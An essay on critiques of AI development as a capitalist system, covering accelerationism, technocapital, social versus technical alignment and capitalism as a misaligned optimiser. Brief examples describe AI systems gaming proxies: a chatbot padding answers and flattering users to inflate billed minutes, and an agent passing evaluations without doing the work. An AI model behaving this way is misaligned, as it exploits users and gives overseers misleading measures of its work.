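# Critiques of AI development as a capitalist system, and their bearing on AI alignment

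## What technocapital and alignment mean

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Researchers usually treat it as a problem between a developer and a model, in which the model does something other than what the developer wants, and this gap becomes dangerous as the model grows more capable. Some writers think this leaves out the developer's own situation, since most leading models come from companies that answer to investors and compete for customers. If a company trains a model to do exactly what the company wants, it is unclear whether the model is aligned, and with whom.

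The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism". *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August 2026 essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, quotes the line and illustrates it with an AI assistant for doctors. The assistant could free a doctor to spend longer with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software might be the same and work perfectly in both cases.

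### Technocapital

Technocapital means technology and capital seen as one self-reinforcing process. Profit pays for machines, which raise profit and so pay for more machines. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, calls this process the "techno-capital machine", a phrase he credits to the philosopher Nick Land. In his account, specialisation and trade push prices down, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things. Entrepreneurs invent new goods to meet this demand, and they need more workers and machines to make them. Andreessen names intelligence and energy as the main inputs, and AI is very important to his account because cheaper intelligence should speed up every other part of the loop.

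Critics also use the term "technocapital." Verso Books' *a spectre haunts the planet*, a reply to Andreessen from the left, objects that he praises technocapital in general while speaking for one part of it, the large technology companies.

The weak claim about technocapital is that profit and technology reinforce each other, which hardly anyone in this debate denies. The strong claim is that this loop moves in a direction that no investor, manager or government chose or could easily change. Admirers and critics of technocapital both sometimes make the strong claim, but the definition doesn't support it. Managers make decisions at the companies involved, and governments write the rules those managers work under.

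### Technical and social alignment

Technical alignment is research and engineering meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Social alignment is the fit between what the system does and the interests of everyone it affects. The distinction follows Korinek and Balwit (2022). *Aligned with Whom?* uses the term "direct alignment" for the aim of technical work, and defines a system as directly aligned when its goals are consistent with its operator's, whatever harm it does to other people.

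Even direct alignment can fail at several steps. The operator has to work out what she wants and convey it to the system, which then has to turn the goal into suitable actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a man getting ready for a party tells his phone to call Jon, meaning his brother Jonathan, and the phone calls his boss at 11 p.m. The failure was in conveying the goal, since the man knew what he wanted.

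In two more of their examples, an operator named Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. In the first, Mark is dismayed because he never wanted polarisation. He gave the system too narrow a goal, so direct alignment has failed. In the second, Mark learns about the polarisation and carries on. The system is now doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social. The model could be identical in both examples, so an engineer who inspected it would also need to know how Mark responded to tell which failure had occurred.

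Many common definitions of alignment do not make clear whose goals an AI system should serve. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, worries about machines whose objectives fail to match "our own", but it is unclear who "we" are. By contrast, Korinek and Balwit point out that the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants.

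Social alignment has the added difficulty that people rarely all want the same thing. Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal case in which society has a complete ranking of all the relevant options and operates the AI system itself, so the two kinds of alignment coincide. No real society has such a ranking. Condorcet noticed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every method of combining people's preferences can fail to produce a consistent ranking unless one person dictates the result.

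So Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about whether B is better than C. A system counts as socially aligned if its choices never contradict the rankings on which society generally agrees. This makes social alignment achievable, but somewhat undemanding on the issues that critics of capitalism want to raise. For example, a company whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms that rival. Korinek and Balwit still count the system as socially aligned, because existing norms permit such competition as long as it benefits consumers and stays within the law. A socialist might answer that those norms are themselves in dispute.

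### A chatbot paid by the minute

Four more terms are easiest to explain with a hypothetical company that sells a chatbot and charges ten cents per minute of conversation. Customers ask it about tax forms, sick pets and quarrels with neighbours. The managers would like to know whether the chatbot helps these people, but they cannot measure that across a million conversations. They instead train the model to increase the minutes of conversation, which they can measure.

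Minutes of use are a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for a goal. Pursuing a proxy hard can raise it without advancing the goal. Minutes work well enough for a while, because people stay longer with a chatbot that is useful to them. But suppose a clear answer to a tax question takes three minutes and earns thirty cents. Training that rewards minutes will sooner or later favour a nine-minute answer, padded with compliments and needless questions, with the useful line at the end. That answer earns ninety cents, so the customer pays three times as much for the same help.

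If the managers care only about revenue, the chatbot is aligned with them but misaligned with their customers. If they sincerely wanted to help, they are in the same position as the dismayed Mark, and they also have a technical problem. How they respond when someone shows them the chart of answer lengths will show whether they are sincere, because shortening the answers will cost them money.

An **externality** is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is therefore missing from its price. Suppose a customer complains to the chatbot about his neighbour's fence. The chatbot agrees with everything he says, since agreement keeps him talking, and he decides to sue. The neighbour now has to hire a lawyer, whose bill is not included in the chatbot's price of ten cents a minute. Korinek and Balwit ask that someone weigh these outside costs and benefits as society would,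 but the company, left to itself, has little reason to. They do not ask for an AI system with no externalities. In their view, a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having.

The neighbour's trouble began with a conversation that nobody at the company read. Such gaps in oversight are typical of a **principal-agent problem**, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you (the agent) to serve your interests when you (the principal) cannot fully observe or control them. The chatbot business has a chain of these relationships. The customer relies on the chatbot and cannot tell whether nine minutes were necessary, the managers rely on the model, and the investors rely on the managers. Economists have mostly taken the agent's goals as given and looked for contracts that reward the agent for doing what the principal wants. Korinek and Balwit observe that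 with AI, the principal has to give the agent its goals in the first place, which is in some ways a more basic task. Tight control does not solve the problem, because an agent without discretion cannot use the greater speed or knowledge that was the reason for delegating.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, formally models a firm whose owner gives computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit, but it also values a proxy score, which it might earn by passing an evaluation without doing the work the evaluation was meant to check. The owner gets nothing from the score and cannot directly enforce how the agent divides the capacity between the two. At the chatbot company, the agent might keep sessions open after customers have gone to bed, which would increase the logged minutes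 and, a little later, the demands for refunds.

The managers will want to fix the open sessions quickly, but they have less reason to fix the nine-minute tax answer because it makes money. This is probably the simplest reason to expect commercial pressure to do more for technical alignment than for social alignment, and the real industry shows some sign of this pattern. According to *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, the big developers have put effort into making models better at using the web and email and at staying within their guardrails, while the major models still flatter users far more than humans do. This is an essay's observation, not a measurement of anyone's motives, and flattery may be harder to remove than it looks. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix such behavior, since they can lose customers who notice that they are being exploited.

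Whether it loses them depends partly on the competition. A **race to the bottom** is competition in which each company cuts safety because it expects its rivals to do so. Suppose the chatbot company has one rival, and both have a new version that needs three months of testing for harmful flattery. If both companies test, each earns $10 million. If only one tests, the other reaches the market first and earns $14 million, while the company that tested earns $4 million. If neither tests, customers grow wary of chatbots and each company earns $7 million. Skipping the tests pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies skip them and earn $7 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if both had tested.

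Suppose instead that customers dislike corner-cutting enough that a company earns only $9 million if it alone cuts corners. Each company then does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is testing or cutting corners. A believable promise to test could now be enough, whereas under the first set of numbers a promise does little unless somebody enforces it. People who speak of a race to the bottom in AI do not always say which of these situations they mean.

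### How companies pay for frontier AI

Unlike the chatbot company, which could start small, a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, has to pay for huge amounts of computing before customers pay for the finished model. Google can draw on its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to investors and get much of their computing capacity from larger technology companies, which build the data centres partly out of their own earnings and increasingly with borrowed money. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX were set to make up to $828 billion in capital investments in 2026, and that in the third quarter all of them except Microsoft spent more on such investments than their operations brought in. Investors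 get their money back only if large profits arrive later, or if other people go on believing that they will. Some of the bills are also fixed in advance. Anthropic's share filing showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 against computing contracts worth $630 billion. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that the company must pay 70% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, which is about 27 times the half-year's revenue. Anthropic may well grow enough to cover these payments, since revenue had risen fourteenfold in a year, but the contracts mean that it has to, and a manager who wants to delay a profitable model must take that into account.

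### Five positions and four questions

Writers on technocapital and AI fall roughly into five camps. Accelerationists such as Andreessen hold that the feedback loop between markets and technology benefits people, and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. Others regard capitalism as an optimiser that is already misaligned. *alignment at large bending the arc of history towards life*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes technological capitalism as a largely autonomous superintelligence that has raised living standards for two centuries but is at odds with human and planetary flourishing. Socialists see the pursuit of profit and growth as the real alignment problem, as do post-growth economists, who want rich countries to aim for wellbeing within environmental limits instead of rising GDP. Theorists of gradual disempowerment fear that people will lose their influence over the economy,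 culture and the state as AI takes over the work that made them necessary, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its operator. Some AI companies, most prominently Anthropic, maintain that commerce can promote safety, because a company that sells safe models can push its rivals to match its practices.

The camps disagree on four questions. One is whether profit goals make AI systems behave worse, so that a model told to maximise a company's earnings deceives or cuts corners more than it otherwise would. Experimenters can test this directly, which is unusual in arguments about capitalism.

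Another disagreement is whether markets punish unsafe AI or reward it. The accelerationist case depends on markets punishing it, as does the expectation that safe companies will win customers. A narrower disagreement, about company structure, is whether a company can bind itself to a public mission and keep to it once investors have put in sums like those above. The last is over how to steer the industry, with options that include regulation, taxes, public ownership and deliberately slowing gains in AI capability. People who agree on the other three questions may still disagree on this one, since a person can think that markets reward unsafe AI and still doubt that a government would do better.

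## The view that technocapital should be left to run

Accelerationists want technological and economic change to go faster, and most of them don't want governments to interfere with it. They disagree about who would benefit. The philosopher Nick Land makes no promise that humans will, while Marc Andreessen expects abundance for them. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, think physics largely settles the question. Left-wing accelerationists want faster change without capitalism.

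### Capitalism and AI as one process

Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and later moved to Shanghai. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that the thesis in his title had guided all his interests for twenty years. Teleology concerns ends or purposes, so the thesis is that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end. Land usually goes further and treats them as a single process.

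Land's remarks rest on two parallels. The first is that people who study markets and people who study machine intelligence both talk about self-organisation, meaning order that nobody designed. Economists describe prices that emerge from millions of trades. Complexity researchers describe almost randomly wired circuits that settle into regular behaviour, and simple robot parts that act in a coordinated way once assembled. The second parallel is with politics, because some people who had worked on building AI were now asking what security measures could protect the public from it, and they reminded him of people who want to regulate markets. He has since made a stronger claim. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, a recent interview conducted and published by the philosopher Vincent Lê, he calls AI safety and anti-capitalism "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing".

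These parallels show that the same vocabulary fits both subjects, but they don't show that the subjects are identical. Ant colonies and hurricanes also organise themselves, and they are not stock markets. Companies do build AI for profit, and AI may raise their profits, but that is only the weak claim about technocapital.

Land set out the idea in *Meltdown*, a 1994 essay closer to science fiction than to economics. In it, markets "learn to manufacture intelligence", and trade and technology feed each other until social order collapses in a "technocapital singularity". Governments, which he calls part of the "Human Security System", try to take control and fail. The essay's best-known line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land writes that capital has human features only because it is still underdeveloped, and that man is "a problem, drag" for it to overcome.

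The essay also contains something like a forecast. Land lists dates at which history passes a threshold and speeds up, beginning with 1500, 1756 and 1884 and ending with 2010 and 2011. Each gap is half the length of the last (256 years, then 128, down to a single year), so the series runs out in 2012, and no singularity happened that year. His preference among AI methods has held up better. He favoured "connectionist" AI, meaning networks that learn from data, over expert systems that follow hand-written rules, and today's language models are such networks. In *The Faith of Nick Land*, an interview published by Compact in autumn 2025, he treats these models as a triumph for "liberal technology", because people train them without being able to program them and "no one knows what's going on in an LLM".

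A language model's inner workings are decentralised in Land's sense, but a few very large companies decide what to train, on which data and in whose data centres. I therefore don't think language models do much to vindicate decentralisation.

### When the means becomes the end

Land later recast his idea in more economic terms as "teleoplexy". *Teleoplexy*, an essay excerpted by its publisher Urbanomic, starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's account of roundabout production. A fisherman who spends a week making a net catches nothing that week but far more afterwards. He has diverted effort from consumption into equipment, and Land argues that saving and technology are so entangled in this act that they differ only formally.

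The net is still a means to an end, since the fisherman wants fish. But if he has competitors who spend their extra earnings on better nets, they can undersell him, so he has to do the same, and next year they all have to do it again. The purpose of the business is now to improve its equipment, and the fish are a way to pay for it. Lê calls this a "means-ends reversal" and compares it to the AI safety thesis that an intelligent system with almost any goal will seek resources and power as useful means. But he thinks AI safety researchers stop just short of a full reversal, because in their account the system still has its original goal.

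Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) describes the same loop as positive feedback. In Land's view, commerce and industry stimulate each other without the negative feedback that a thermostat uses to correct any drift from a set temperature. The process therefore "grows in order to grow", and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

Current spending on AI gives this picture some support. Large technology companies are spending huge amounts of money on data centres, some of it borrowed, partly because each fears falling behind the others. But their shareholders and lenders expect a return, and they want the money for ordinary human purposes. Customers also have to want something the data centres produce. Land's reversal would be complete only if machines owned the capital and bought the output. He thinks things are heading that way, but competition among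 human-owned companies does not show that they are.

### The e/acc argument

Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), both pseudonyms, reach a similar conclusion from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a quick list of points published that July. Their argument, put in order, is as follows.

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it takes in more energy from its surroundings, a process they call dissipative adaptation, after work by the physicist Jeremy England. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy.
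2. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of the first step.
3. Intelligence works on a shorter timescale than evolution. It lets an organism spot patterns that help it to get resources.
4. Individuals combine into "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete. Under capitalism, resources usually flow to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole.
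5. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence, which finds energy and utility and uses them to maintain civilisation and make it grow.
6. Such a system adapts faster when its parts vary more. Central control suppresses variety, and the controllers' models are too crude for a chaotic system anyway.
7. People should therefore let the system adapt by itself and hasten its limit, the "technocapital singularity". Doing so follows the "will of the universe".

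The notes don't favor biological life over other kinds. Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. The notes answer the fear that unconscious machines might replace us by claiming that such "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They offer no evidence for this, and bacteria have evolved successfully without consciousness, as far as anyone knows.

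The physics theorem behind the first step, which Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s, cannot by itself show that history favours whatever burns the most energy. Roughly, the theorem is that a process that produces an amount of entropy ΔS is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as the same process run backwards, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This explains why a smashed egg does not reassemble itself. But whether someone smashes the egg or leaves it in its box depends on how easily each outcome can come about, which the theorem does not cover.

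Even if it could, the argument would still need a reason to want what the universe favours, and the notes don't give one. A reader's comment below them illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body ought to return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the ecology, but his patient has no reason to accept the advice. The argument also changes its wording, from matter turning free energy into *entropy* at the start to civilisation turning it into *utility* by the end. Thermodynamics doesn't justify that change, which brings in most of what people care about. A forest fire, for example, is very effective at producing entropy.

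An accelerationist could say instead that growth has made people healthier and richer and will continue to. I think this is a much better argument, but it is about human welfare and does not depend on dissipative adaptation.

### Fisher's theorem and welfare

The sixth step relies on a result in population genetics. Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection says that selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In the simplest version, type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grows at rate *wᵢ*, and the average growth rate is *w̄*. Types that grow faster than average gain share, and it follows that

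d*w̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ*(*wᵢ* − *w̄*)²

The right-hand side is the variance. If every type grows at the same rate, selection has nothing to work on.

If half the companies in an industry, by revenue, grow by 10% a year and half by 2%, the average is 6% and the variance is 0.0016, so average growth rises at first by about 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster companies take over. The theorem does not explain why those companies grow faster. They may have better products, or they may be selling padded answers, like the chatbot company in the earlier example. In the second case, the industry gets "fitter" at its customers' expense, because fitness here means growth, which is sometimes a poor proxy for welfare.

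The example also counts against the policy that Jezos and bayeslord draw from it. As the fast-growing companies take over, the variance falls towards zero and the improvement stops, unless something renews the variety. New companies may do that, but so may antitrust law, a form of the top-down intervention that e/acc distrusts.

Selection also works by letting most variants fail. This is acceptable with restaurants, because when one fails, its neighbours survive and can learn from it. But if one company's AI system could do irreversible damage to everybody, other companies would not be insulated from its failure, and more variation among systems would raise the chance of such a failure. Someone who thinks AI cannot do such damage will not be persuaded, but that is a disagreement about AI rather than natural selection.

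### Andreessen's promise

Andreessen lists Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but he disagrees with Land on the point that matters most to Land, which is whether the techno-capital machine serves humans. Andreessen says "It serves us" and that it may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

He argues on economic grounds that a fall in the price of something is equivalent to a raise for everyone who buys it. If intelligence and energy become cheap enough, he says, physical goods should become as cheap as pencils. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to everyone else. He also expects wages to rise, because technology makes workers more productive, and he thinks the principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment however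 good the machines become. He envisions a human population of 50 billion or more on Earth, and eventually people living on other planets.

Much of the historical argument is right. As Andreessen notes, in 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. The problem is extending the argument to the future. Nordhaus's figure is an average of how producers and the rest of society shared the gains from past innovations, so we cannot infer from it how they will share the gains from AI. It also does not subtract harm to third parties, such as the neighbour in the earlier example who had to hire a lawyer. Comparative advantage means that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, but the weaker party's wage might still be too low to live on if machines can do the same work for very little.

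Land would say that the machine served people for as long as it depended on them, so the two men could agree about its effects up to now. In Sobchak's interview with him, *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (*The Spectator*, 27 October 2025), Land said that acceleration "isn't progress" but "a kind of entropy with speed attached", and that the only agency left to people is "alignment", by which he meant cooperating with the process instead of resisting it. AI researchers use the word for the reverse, fitting machines to human purposes.

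Andreessen's venture capital firm has continued to publish material about both men. In October 2025 it devoted part of a podcast, Dell, Boyle and colleagues' *Monitoring the Situation #3* (2025), to discussing who Land is, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's 2023 episode *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. Andreessen invests in technology companies, so he gains if people believe the hopeful version, which is a reason to check his arguments but not evidence that they are false.

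### Speed without capitalism

Left accelerationists think Land and Andreessen give capitalism too much credit. Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek set out their programme in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), written for the website Critical Legal Thinking. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They say capitalism moves fast but only in profitable directions, so it produces patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They recall that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would come to work three hours a day, which has not happened despite enormous advances in technology.

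Their remedy is to repurpose the existing systems of production, finance and logistics "towards common ends", rather than smash them or retreat into small local communities. This requires economic planning, with the help of large-scale data and computer models. Their symbol for this planning is Project Cybersyn, an attempt in Chile in the early 1970s to coordinate nationalised industry through a telex network and a central computer. They admit that Cybersyn failed, as did similar Soviet experiments, and blame the political and technical limits of the time. A military coup ended the Chilean project in 1973, so it is poor evidence for or against such planning.

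Land replied that left-wing accelerationists had drawn a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological acceleration. He wrote that anything that can consistently feed acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", and he therefore dismissed left-wing accelerationism.

This reply makes Land's thesis impossible to refute. If a socialist government planned its economy with computers and invented things faster than any market economy, Land's definition would count that government as running capital. The thesis therefore no longer tells us anything about what Williams and Srnicek want to replace, which is private ownership, profit and markets. Whether technology would advance as fast without them is a factual question that a definition can't answer. Land has a stronger argument from the historical record, since left accelerationists have no working example,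 and he observed in 2017 that the movement had mostly dissolved back into ordinary socialist politics.

### Must central control fail?

If technocapital must be left to run, then the left accelerationists are wrong, and so is nearly everyone who wants to regulate AI. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among the people closest to each transaction. A shopkeeper, for example, learns that her customers have stopped buying a brand of tea before any ministry could. Prices transmit this knowledge, and a planner who abolishes prices loses it. Jezos and bayeslord add an engineering argument that regulators see only part of the system and use simple models of it, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can ruin the whole system.

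This is a strong argument against comprehensive planning, and the Soviet record supports it. Better computers would solve only part of the problem, because some of the knowledge planners need does not exist until people face a real choice with their own money. Williams and Srnicek probably underrate this limit when they place their hopes in economic modelling.

The argument against central planning is much weaker against rules. A government can ban lead in petrol without knowing how much petrol people want or at what price, as long as it knows that lead is poisonous. Requiring companies to test AI models before release is similar, though regulators can choose bad tests or keep using outdated ones. Companies also rely on central planning internally. A frontier AI company decides centrally what to train and signs contracts for computing power years in advance, and accelerationists do not expect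 it to fail for that reason.

Andreessen's best example of harmful control is nuclear power. He blames excessive caution for stopping its spread, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. If he is right about the cause, the world lost a great deal of clean energy, and people who want to slow AI should take the possibility of a similar loss seriously. But the alternative he praises, President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, was a target set by a central government.

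The appeal to chaos also applies to an unregulated economy. If nobody can predict how a complex economy will respond to a regulation, it is hard to see how anyone can predict that it will do well without one. Yet the notes make confident predictions about where the unregulated system is heading.

Land no longer seems sure that control must fail. He told Compact that Donald Trump's return to office had sent him "back to the drawing board" on politics, because he had expected a different near future. In the conversation with Lê, he says that the Chinese were for a long time "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening", and he describes capitalism as an anomaly that broke out where societies failed to contain it. He says it started in northern Italy because the city states could not agree among themselves, so a military engineer whom one city turned away could sell his invention to its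 rival. Land worries that a China without serious competitors would contain capitalism again.

This is a large concession, because a process that societies held back for centuries is not irresistible. They held it back through coordination, which companies in a race to the bottom lack. Lê still defends inevitability by saying that politics can change only capitalism's speed, never its destination, and Land agrees. But people who want AI capabilities to grow slowly enough for safety research to keep up are mostly asking for control over the speed.

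## The view that capitalism is already a misaligned optimiser

Land thinks capitalism and AI are a single process, and he is content to let it run. Other writers accept much of his description but find it alarming. They think companies and markets already form a powerful artificial agent that pursues a goal few people share. On this view, the alignment problem is older than computers, and AI companies are giving a new tool to a system that nobody has aligned.

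These writers use "optimiser" for any process that keeps pushing some quantity up, whether or not the process is conscious. Evolution optimises for surviving offspring, and they say capitalism optimises for money.

### Companies as agents

In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) starts from a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. A company fits this definition. It collects sales figures, stores knowledge in databases and in its employees' heads, makes decisions through set procedures, and acts by signing contracts or suing people. Kuipers puts governments, unions and churches in the same "genus" because they can do these things too.

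Even a thermostat meets the definition of an agent, because it senses and acts, so calling a company an agent doesn't show that it is clever or dangerous. Kuipers's worry rests more on selection. Companies that fail to accumulate wealth go under, so the survivors tend to be good at accumulating it. Companies also have no fixed lifespan, so they can earn compound interest for longer than a person can. At 5% a year, a sum grows about 2.7 times in 20 years and 19 times in 60.

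The novelist Charles Stross notes that the typical lifespan of a company on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. This point is weaker than it looks, because when a rival buys a failing company, much of its capital survives under new owners. This is one reason to look for the long-lived agent in capital as a whole rather than in any one company.

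Stross made the comparison in a talk to a hackers' congress in December 2017, published as Stross (2018), *Dude, you broke the future!*. Ted Chiang published a similar idea the same month in his essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Both discuss Elon Musk's fear of an AI system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limit. The usual example is an AI that turns the solar system into paperclips, and Musk had offered one that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang finds it odd that so intelligent a machine would never ask whether its plan was a good idea. He calls the ability to question its own plan "insight", and says we are "already surrounded by machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", namely corporations.

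Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". Whether they make beer or sell insurance, they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bankrupt or gets bought. Like Lê, he sees a parallel with AI systems that seek resources whatever their goal.

Stross's fullest example is the system of car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers, which sells cars and, as a side effect, kills about 1.25 million people a year. The system also shapes the rules it works under. In the 1960s, the British transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw railway closures and a surge in road building while he owned shares in a motorway construction company. But Stross also credits regulation with making cars much safer than they were in the 1930s, when brakes on all four wheels were an optional extra. Even if the car industry is a runaway optimiser, governments have managed to control it to some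 extent.

### Traps without a villain

"Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, offers an influential explanation of why decent managers would go along with this. The essay is named after a god whose worshippers were said to sacrifice their children. In one example, rats live on an island with plenty of food and have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short. A group of rats that gives up art to forage more loses fewer of its young, so its descendants take over, and after some generations no rat makes art. None of the rats wanted this, but any rat that went back to making art would only starve sooner.

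Alexander thinks a clothing manufacturer in a cutthroat market is in the same position. The manufacturer may want to pay his workers more, but a rival who pays less can undercut him. This is the same race to the bottom as the one over safety tests, but over wages. Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, science and electoral politics, so his argument applies to more than capitalism, but it does explain how a market could behave as if it had a goal that none of its members holds.

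He also lists things that slow the process. Resources are sometimes abundant, physical limits make some kinds of cruelty unprofitable, companies have to please customers, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that he is still too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish. The reply suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish.

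A small amount of decency can matter. If a shirt costs $20 and customers will pay 5% more for one from a decent factory, the manufacturer has an extra dollar per shirt to spend on wages. But customers have to be able to tell which factory is decent, and the dollar won't be enough if decent conditions add $2 to the cost of each shirt. The effect therefore depends on how much decent conditions cost and how visible they are to customers, which varies a lot between industries.

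Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilisation, takes the argument further. A LessWrong essay credits him with the idea that technological capitalism is a largely autonomous superintelligence. In the essay's version, the system's objective is to turn as much of the world as possible into capital, including trees, whales and children's minds. Companies and people do the computing in parallel, some searching for new ways to make money and others exploiting the ways that already work. Money is especially useful to accumulate because its owner can convert it into political power, military power or favourable publicity.

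Whales are an awkward example, since most countries agreed in the 1980s to stop hunting them commercially. The agreement came only after whalers had nearly wiped out several species, but it suggests that the system can be restrained.

### Capital as an agent

*Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (Carissimo and Korecki, 2024) describes capital using the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards.

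A *unit of capital* is the smallest amount of quantified value, such as a cent. Each unit gives its holder some ability to observe and act. One cent allows very little, while a million dollars can pay for market research and a small factory. The model represents profit as new units generated by some of these actions.

An *agent of capital* is whoever or whatever decides what a set of units does. It can be a person, a company, a country or an algorithm, and its power is simply the number of units it controls. An agent that controls the set *U* tries to maximise

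π(*U*) = Σₜ Σₓ γᵗ *r*(*x*, *t*)

where *r*(*x*, *t*) is the new capital that unit *x* earns at time *t*. The sum runs over all the units in *U* and all times from the present onwards. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low γ means that the agent cares little about later rewards.

Suppose the chatbot company could earn $100,000 this year by padding its answers, but nothing afterwards because its customers would leave. Honest answers would earn $30,000 every year, which is worth $30,000/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is the discount factor. The two choices are equal at γ = 0.7. The company pads its answers if γ is 0.5, since honest answers are then worth only $60,000, but stays honest if γ is 0.9, when they are worth $300,000.

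The formalism helps separate shortsightedness from indifference. A patient company treats its customers better than an impatient one with the same goal. But the neighbour who had to hire a lawyer because of the chatbot's flattery isn't counted in the sum, so no amount of patience will help him. Under the same model, a recommendation algorithm that takes in user data and produces profitable engagement is an agent of capital, just as its owner is.

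The model assumes this goal, so it cannot show that real companies or people have it. Carissimo and Korecki admit that "maximum capital" is not well defined in a world where new products and actions keep appearing, and that people also make decisions on grounds they cannot quantify, such as ethics. They call capital artificially intelligent only to the extent that numerical optimisation drives the decisions. They leave checking the model against history, including economic crises, for later.

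The equation describes many competing optimisers, each maximising its own capital, with none maximising the total. Two airlines in a price war, for example, can both end up poorer, which would be strange if they were parts of a single optimiser. It takes a further argument, such as Alexander's, to conclude that these agents together form a system with a direction.

### What happens to the goods that nobody counts

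Suppose capitalism does strongly optimise for profit, and profit leaves out some things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when pursuing such an incomplete proxy does harm. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world but gives a machine a goal that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one feature eventually means reducing another.

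For a simple case, imagine a town with a budget of 10 to divide between consumer goods, *x*, and clean air, *y*. Its welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so the first units of each good matter most. The town now puts a machine in charge that counts only consumer goods. If it starts with few consumer goods and a lot of clean air, this happens:

| Consumer goods | Clean air | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
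| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The machine raises the town's welfare until the split is even. After that, welfare falls, slowly at first. Moving from 5 units of consumer goods to 6 lowers it by about 0.02, while moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 0.84. The machine's own score rises throughout, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles anywhere, every uncounted good ends up at its lowest possible level. In the town that level is zero, which limits the damage. Their main theorem, about unlimited damage, needs two conditions. Roughly, a big enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or bad, and at least one uncounted good must be able to fall far enough.

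The town's welfare could instead be −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*), with the same budget, and air quality could fall below zero. An even split gives about −0.01. At *x* = 15 and *y* = −5, welfare is about −148, and at *x* = 20 and *y* = −10 it is about −22,000. Welfare falls this fast because each extra consumer good adds almost nothing, while each further loss of clean air does more harm than the last.

Profit is an incomplete proxy because it omits externalities. But the theorem assumes that the machine pursues a fixed goal for ever, and the goals in real economies change. A pollution tax, for example, makes companies account for clean air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who regularly updates the machine's goal can keep gaining from it, at least until the things she cares about matter equally at the margin. For this to work, the goal has to include the things that currently matter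 most to her, and the machine must not waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or stop her from changing its goal.

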